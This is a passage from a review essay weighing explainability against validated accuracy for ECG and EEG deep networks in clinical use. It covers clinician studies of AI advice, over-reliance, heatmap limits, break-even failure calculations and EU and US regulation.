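Barry and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 29 clinicians who had used the network in Yao's trial. The clinicians came from the five teams that had followed its recommendations most often and the five that had followed them least often. Most of their complaints were practical. Alerts arrived by email, outside the patient's record, and sometimes concerned people whose heart disease was already known. One clinician "started almost disregarding" them after a few such cases. Clinicians gave the lack of an explanation as one of several reasons why results were hard to discuss with patients. They rarely opened the full report, so few would have seen an explanation there.

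Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service, including emergency doctors, cardiologists and general practitioners. Most did not feel they had to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. Some compared the algorithm's decision-making to their own judgement, which also relies partly on instinct. An emergency doctor with too much to attend to said, "I actually want to know less." A few wanted explanations, for example to learn a system's weaknesses or to reassure patients.

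The interviewees gave these answers about an imagined future system that they assumed was accurate. Most of them distrusted the ECG software they already had, and several had learned during their training to ignore it. A doctor can't assume that a new network is accurate in their own hospital, and an explanation might be one way to find out that it isn't.

The interviewees also liked a display that coloured the relevant part of the ECG, but they seemed to care little that an explainable algorithm had produced it. One said that the colouring "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws." This is worrying because a heatmap can look convincing without matching what the network computes.

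Clinicians may also act differently from how they say they do. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analysed 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings. Those with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. Those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%, so doctors do not simply become more critical with experience. Many of the roughly 70% of readings left unchanged may have been right, so leaving them unchanged is not necessarily over-reliance.

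### Why higher accuracy may only mean more agreement

Trust is how much confidence clinicians say they have in a system. Correct reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without improving correct reliance, and can even raise accuracy at the same time.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and a network is right in 90% of cases. An explanation makes doctors more willing to follow its advice, but doesn't help them tell good advice from bad:

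| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that doctors follow | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong advice that doctors reject | 40% | 20% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 58% | 74% |

Overall accuracy rises by 16 points, but doctors catch only half as many of the network's mistakes. Simply telling them how accurate the network was might have had the same effect. A study has to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice to show that an explanation does more than persuade doctors.

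The most relevant EEG experiment found a benefit, but this doubt applies to it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the EEG. Each scored about 12 hours of recordings, working without help, with a deep network's marks, or with the same marks plus explanations. The researchers call the last version a "white box", although the network was as opaque as before. The explanations were its confidence scores, its decision threshold and heatmaps made with DeepLift, the method that did best in the tests on simulated EEG.

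When the professionals used the network to review scoring they had already done, explanations improved their median performance in detecting individual arousals by about 30% compared with the network's marks alone, but took more time. Most participants preferred to have the network's help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

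The 30% figure measures agreement with the clinical standard that the researchers used to train the network. On this measure, the network alone significantly outperformed the unaided professionals. Anyone who accepted more of its marks would therefore tend to score better, even if the explanations didn't help them judge which marks were right. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because participants saw them together with the confidence scores.

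*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* has a similar limitation, because all the AI advice was correct and following it was always the right decision. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came with a mark on the X-ray, and those who were not experts in the task gained most.

Only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods had real users carry out real tasks, according to reviews cited by Kraft and colleagues.

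### When the network is wrong

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real systems may be wrong less often, which could make each mistake harder to catch.

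Explanations don't seem to protect clinicians much from a model's bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a deliberately biased model gave them advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

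Showing clinicians a model's confidence may also be unsafe. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores greatly increased their trust but also led them to over-rely on the system, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Kraft's participants also saw confidence scores but did better, perhaps because their network was more reliable than they were.

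In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they prescribed for simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a safe or an unsafe AI recommendation with four explanations and could revise their doses.

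The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations per scenario compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong but not to have used the explanations to find out what.

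For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice, which suggests that they often rejected the unsafe advice. For fluid, the doses were about equally far from both. Since every doctor saw all four explanations, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse without them. How useful the doctors rated an explanation was unrelated to how much they looked at it, which shows that questionnaires are a poor way to evaluate explanations.

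An explanation can also lower trust. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, showed two physicians GradCAM heatmaps from a network that predicted a patient's sex from the ECG. The heatmaps highlighted different parts of different heartbeats, and neither physician could connect the highlights to a consistent feature. Both became less confident in the network. Their reaction may have been reasonable, since the network was only 74% accurate, but GradCAM locates features in time poorly and could have produced equally confusing heatmaps for a much better network. The physicians made no clinical decisions, so the study can't show whether their lower confidence would have helped patients.

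Given these trials and experiments, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that current explanations make a network safer to use. Patients have benefited from alerts that came without explanations, and the best evidence for explanations comes from eight sleep professionals, assessed with a measure that rewards agreement with the network. Hospitals could test the claim fairly cheaply by adding an explanation to a random half of their alerts and recording separately how often doctors act on true alarms and how often they dismiss false ones. To find missed cases, they would also have to scan some of the patients whom the network did not flag.

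Explanations that doctors can check against the recording may be more likely to help than heatmaps. *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an ECG with written findings for and against each diagnosis. For a slow heart rhythm, one finding in favour is a heart rate below 60 beats per minute. If the system reports a close match but the trace shows a rate of 80, the doctor has a concrete reason to reject its diagnosis. For a prediction such as death within 90 days, however, the trace may contain no finding that would settle whether the network is right.

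## When higher accuracy justifies a less transparent model

When a doctor can't check a network's prediction against the trace, the network's accuracy has to justify its use. This justification is strongest in screening, where a second test catches the false alarms, and weaker when treatment follows directly from the prediction. Accuracy alone is of little use in research on what a disease does to the body.

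*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers arguing over whether clinical AI has to be explainable. It finds no consensus and no trend in either direction over the six years the papers span.

### The case for insisting on readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data already consist of meaningful features, she writes, there is often no significant difference between a logistic regression and a deep network. A readable model can even be more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with it and improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data,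 but interpreting the results revealed problems in the dataset and false assumptions about its origins. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

This argument fits engineered features better than raw signals, because turning voltages into features can discard information. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where the inputs are also raw, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability there without losing accuracy. The additive model that predicts structural heart disease from named ECG findings is a partial example, because a network still estimates those findings.

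Another of Rudin's arguments applies even if the network is more accurate. Doctors often have information about a patient that the model wasn't given. If a patient takes a drug that widens the QRS complex, a doctor using a logistic regression can look up how much the QRS duration added to the risk score and discount it. With a network, the wide QRS complex may have affected the score heavily or not at all, so the doctor can't tell how much to correct it.

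Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

The stricter rule would be of limited help in choosing between models for EEG analysis. It would not have favoured the pipelines that performed as well as networks on the Temple recordings, because they ended in random forests or support vector machines, which are also too hard to follow. The weaker rule would fill a gap, because the trials of ECG alerts included no simpler model for comparison.

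### The case for relying on validated accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London is the most prominent critic of demands for explanations in the literature that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed. In the passages they quote, he argues that doctors know too little about the causes of disease to insist on explanations. Doctors routinely use treatments that work for unknown reasons, and rigorous testing is often a better guide than the theories meant to explain the results. A hospital that chooses a less sensitive test because it is easier to understand will miss some patients whose disease a more sensitive test could have found.

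A medical theory can be easy to understand and still be wrong. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

One reply is that a drug that works in a trial usually works at other hospitals too, while a network may lose accuracy even at another hospital in the same city. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote gives the example of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

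Blackman and Veerapen reply that a network's failure in a new place comes from the algorithm and its training data, and that an explainable model can fail there too. They are right that explaining single predictions is no substitute for testing. But their reply means that each hospital has to test the network for itself, which weakens the comparison with drugs.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals can demand both validation and explanation, and that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. They also point out that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For instance, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail.

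A well-known example from pneumonia care shows how readability can help. Models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This was accurate, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. In a readable model, a doctor can spot the strange effect of asthma and remove it.

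A defender of validation can correctly reply that the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that nobody should use it for a different decision without testing that decision. But a trial would have revealed the danger only by exposing patients to it. With a readable model, a doctor can spot the danger beforehand, at least when the odd feature has a name the doctor recognises.

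### Whether an explanation can justify a single decision

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) take a position between Rudin's and London's. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general but can't justify its prediction for one patient, because users have to rely on intuition to judge whether the explanation makes sense. For single decisions, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on validation instead.

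Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to data such as images, in which a single pixel means nothing. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the viewer can't tell whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But with health records, a doctor who learns that blood glucose raised a patient's risk score knows what glucose is and can judge whether the score is sensible.

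By this reasoning, the objection holds for end-to-end networks on EEG and ECG, because their inputs are voltages, and a single voltage means no more than a single pixel. The reply works for pipelines with engineered features, even when their classifier is too complex to follow. But a doctor may still misread a named feature that the model uses only to cancel noise.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful without matching the model's calculation. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet colleagues rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. When the radiologists saw heatmaps alongside the network's predictions, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the predictions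 alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

That last finding matters because the experiment with sleep professionals couldn't show whether explanations helped them reject bad advice. It is still uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to signals, where highlights are harder to interpret than on an X-ray.

Readable models can also give false reassurance. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports on a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi described an experiment where people were less likely to notice obvious errors in a model that displayed its formula than in one that gave no explanation. Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models for bias, and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs.

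Rudin's case for readable models depends on people finding the faults that those models make visible. An engineer with time to examine every weight may well find them, but a busy doctor looking at one patient's score may not. The advantage of a readable model is therefore probably greater during development and auditing than at the bedside.

### How often a network can fail and still be worth using

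In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions doctors make with it.

A hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 300 have a disease. A readable model finds 240 of them. A deep network should find 261 with the same specificity, but if it has learned a shortcut that doesn't work at this hospital, it finds only 225 and nobody notices the drop.

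Choosing the network therefore gains 21 cases if it works and loses 15 if it fails. If p is the probability of failure, the two choices are expected to find equally many cases when

21 × (1 − p) = 15 × p

p = 21 / (21 + 15) = 21/36, or about 58%

Below that probability, the network is expected to find more cases than the readable model. This tolerance for failure is surprisingly high, but it depends on four assumptions: the readable model works equally well everywhere, a failing network raises no extra false alarms, every missed case does the same harm, and nobody discovers the failure. The table changes one assumption at a time. It expresses gains and losses as numbers of missed cases and assumes a specificity of 90%, which means 970 false alarms among the 9,700 healthy people.

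| Change to the example | Gain if the network works | Loss if it fails | Break-even probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 15 | 58% |
| The readable model also gets worse, finding 230 cases where the network fails | 21 | 5 | 81% |
| Cases lost through failure do three times the usual harm | 21 | 45 | 32% |
| The hospital discovers the failure a quarter of the way through and switches to the readable model | 21 | 3.75 | 85% |
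| Specificity falls to 85% when the network fails, and 50 false alarms are as bad as one missed case | 21 | 24.7 | 46% |
| The same, but five false alarms are as bad as one missed case | 21 | 112 | 16% |

High stakes justify choosing the readable model only if the network's failure would do disproportionate harm, for instance because it misses the most urgent cases. If every missed case did ten times as much harm, the gain would be 210 and the loss 150, and the break-even probability would still be 58%.

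The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose 100 such hospitals use the network and it fails at 30 of them. Overall, the hospitals find 1,020 more cases than they would with the readable model, but the 30 where it fails find 450 fewer. If those 30 serve poorer patients or a group that was rare in the training data, the overall gain may not justify using the network.

Nobody knows in general how likely a network is to fail. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews results from several networks. One that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, had an AUROC of 0.96 in the original study and 0.922 in patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul. In a European test, a network that detects weak hearts did well overall but less well in some groups, such as patients with atrial fibrillation or wide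 QRS complexes. These losses are modest, but published tests may not be typical of the hospitals that end up using a network.

Monitoring helps a lot in the table, but it can be hard in practice. A screening programme usually follows up only the people the network flags, so the cases the network misses go unnoticed. To look for them, the hospital in the example could scan 1,000 people who were not flagged. It would expect to find about four cases if the network was working and about nine if it was failing, but chance variation could easily obscure this difference.

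Testing the network before using it is much more informative. If the hospital ran it on old ECGs from 300 local patients known to have the disease, it would expect about 261 correct results from a working network and 225 from a failing one, which are easy to tell apart. But the patients would have to resemble those in the screening programme. Shaulian and colleagues note that many studies include only people who had both an ECG and a heart scan, and doctors usually order scans for patients they already suspect of having heart disease. The hospital would also have to repeat the test when its equipment or patients changed.

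A hospital can do all this without understanding the network. Testing can therefore address Grote's concern about new settings, but it doesn't help a doctor combine the network's score with other knowledge about a patient.

### Screening, treatment and the withdrawal of care

The last two rows of the table differ only in the harm done by a false alarm. In screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan and some worry. When an alarm leads directly to treatment, a false one can injure a healthy person, so the network must be much less likely to fail before its extra accuracy justifies using it.

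The same network can be suitable for one use but not another. Shaulian and colleagues describe a network that detects dangerously high blood potassium from two ECG channels, with an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.883. If an alert prompts an urgent blood test, the result soon shows whether the network was right. If a doctor instead gives insulin immediately to lower the potassium, a false alarm can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who needed no treatment. Shaulian and colleagues say such networks should not replace the blood test.

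Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes compelling when a system acts on its own, but not when it only advises a clinician. They complain that many papers don't distinguish the two. The distinction is useful but less clear in practice, because a doctor with little time and no independent way to check the advice may follow it almost automatically.

An opaque network is probably hardest to justify in decisions to withdraw life support. Zubler and Tzovara discussed networks that use the EEG to predict whether a patient will recover after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw treatment because the network predicts a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction appears to have been right. Hospitals then can't tell from their own records which of these predictions were wrong. They would need data from patients whose treatment continued regardless of the prediction.

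Families may also need reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) notes that a lack of transparency about why doctors want to stop treatment is a major cause of disputes. It also considers the argument that a more accurate prediction could outweigh the lack of transparency. This argument has some merit, because withdrawing care from a patient who would have recovered is a worse mistake than explaining a decision poorly. But it requires accuracy measured in patients whose outcomes did not depend on the network.

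### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and known risks. It doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI embedded in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The law firm COBALT lists medical devices among those products. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date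 may matter for some hospital software.

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore still lack a full set of agreed standards they can use to show that a network complies.

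It may also remain unclear what kind of explanation is good enough. The EU's earlier data protection law is often said to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Rudin criticized it for not making clear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Similarly, a developer might offer a heatmap to help users interpret a network's output, but tests have shown that some heatmaps hardly depend on what the network learned.

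The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave some developers a reason to make their software transparent. Software that gives doctors recommendations can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for the recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses a signal from a recording system, so a program that reads EEG or ECG voltages can't qualify even if its model is easy to understand.

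### When the product is a claim about biology

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems developed solely for scientific research, so researchers largely have to set their own standard for transparency. The break-even calculation is of little use to them, because a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help them answer their research question.

Suppose a network separates people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.85, while a logistic regression on band powers reaches 0.80. The network's advantage might come from a brain rhythm that nobody has described, from muscle activity caused by tremor, or from the patients' medication. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases, but only the first would be a discovery about the brain. If the advantage comes from medication, the network is more misleading than the regression despite its higher accuracy.

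The logistic regression doesn't prove anything about the brain either, but it suggests a specific claim researchers can test, such as a difference in beta power. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that strange or missing associations in a readable model can alert researchers to bias or errors in the data, which are harder to detect in a black box. It recommends the simpler model when the two are equally accurate. That is too cautious for questions about biology, where a readable model can be more useful even when it is clearly less accurate, as long as it is accurate enough to show that its features carry real information about the disease.

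If a network beats every pipeline after researchers have ruled out leakage and shortcuts, the signal must contain information that the engineered features or the simpler classifier failed to capture. Rudin also accepts using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible. The next step is to identify the missing information and measure it without the network, as the Freiburg group did with slow signals at the forehead.

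Blackman and Veerapen describe a similar tension in the debate over scientific discovery. Some authors hope that explanations of AI systems will lead to new knowledge, while others fear that they will encourage false stories about mechanisms. That fear is justified when researchers treat an explanation as a finding, but much less so when they use it to choose their next experiment.

Accuracy matters more than transparency when researchers use a network only as a measuring instrument. For example, they might use it to label sleep stages in thousands of recordings to find out whether older people get less deep sleep (N3). They can do this without knowing how the network recognises N3, but they need to know whether its mistakes depend on age. Suppose both age groups spend 20% of the night in N3, and the network detects 90% of N3 epochs in younger people but only 80% in older people. If it never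 labels another stage as N3, it will report 18% for the younger group and 16% for the older one, a difference that doesn't exist. The network's average accuracy could be high despite this bias, but researchers could detect the bias by having experts score a sample of nights from each group.
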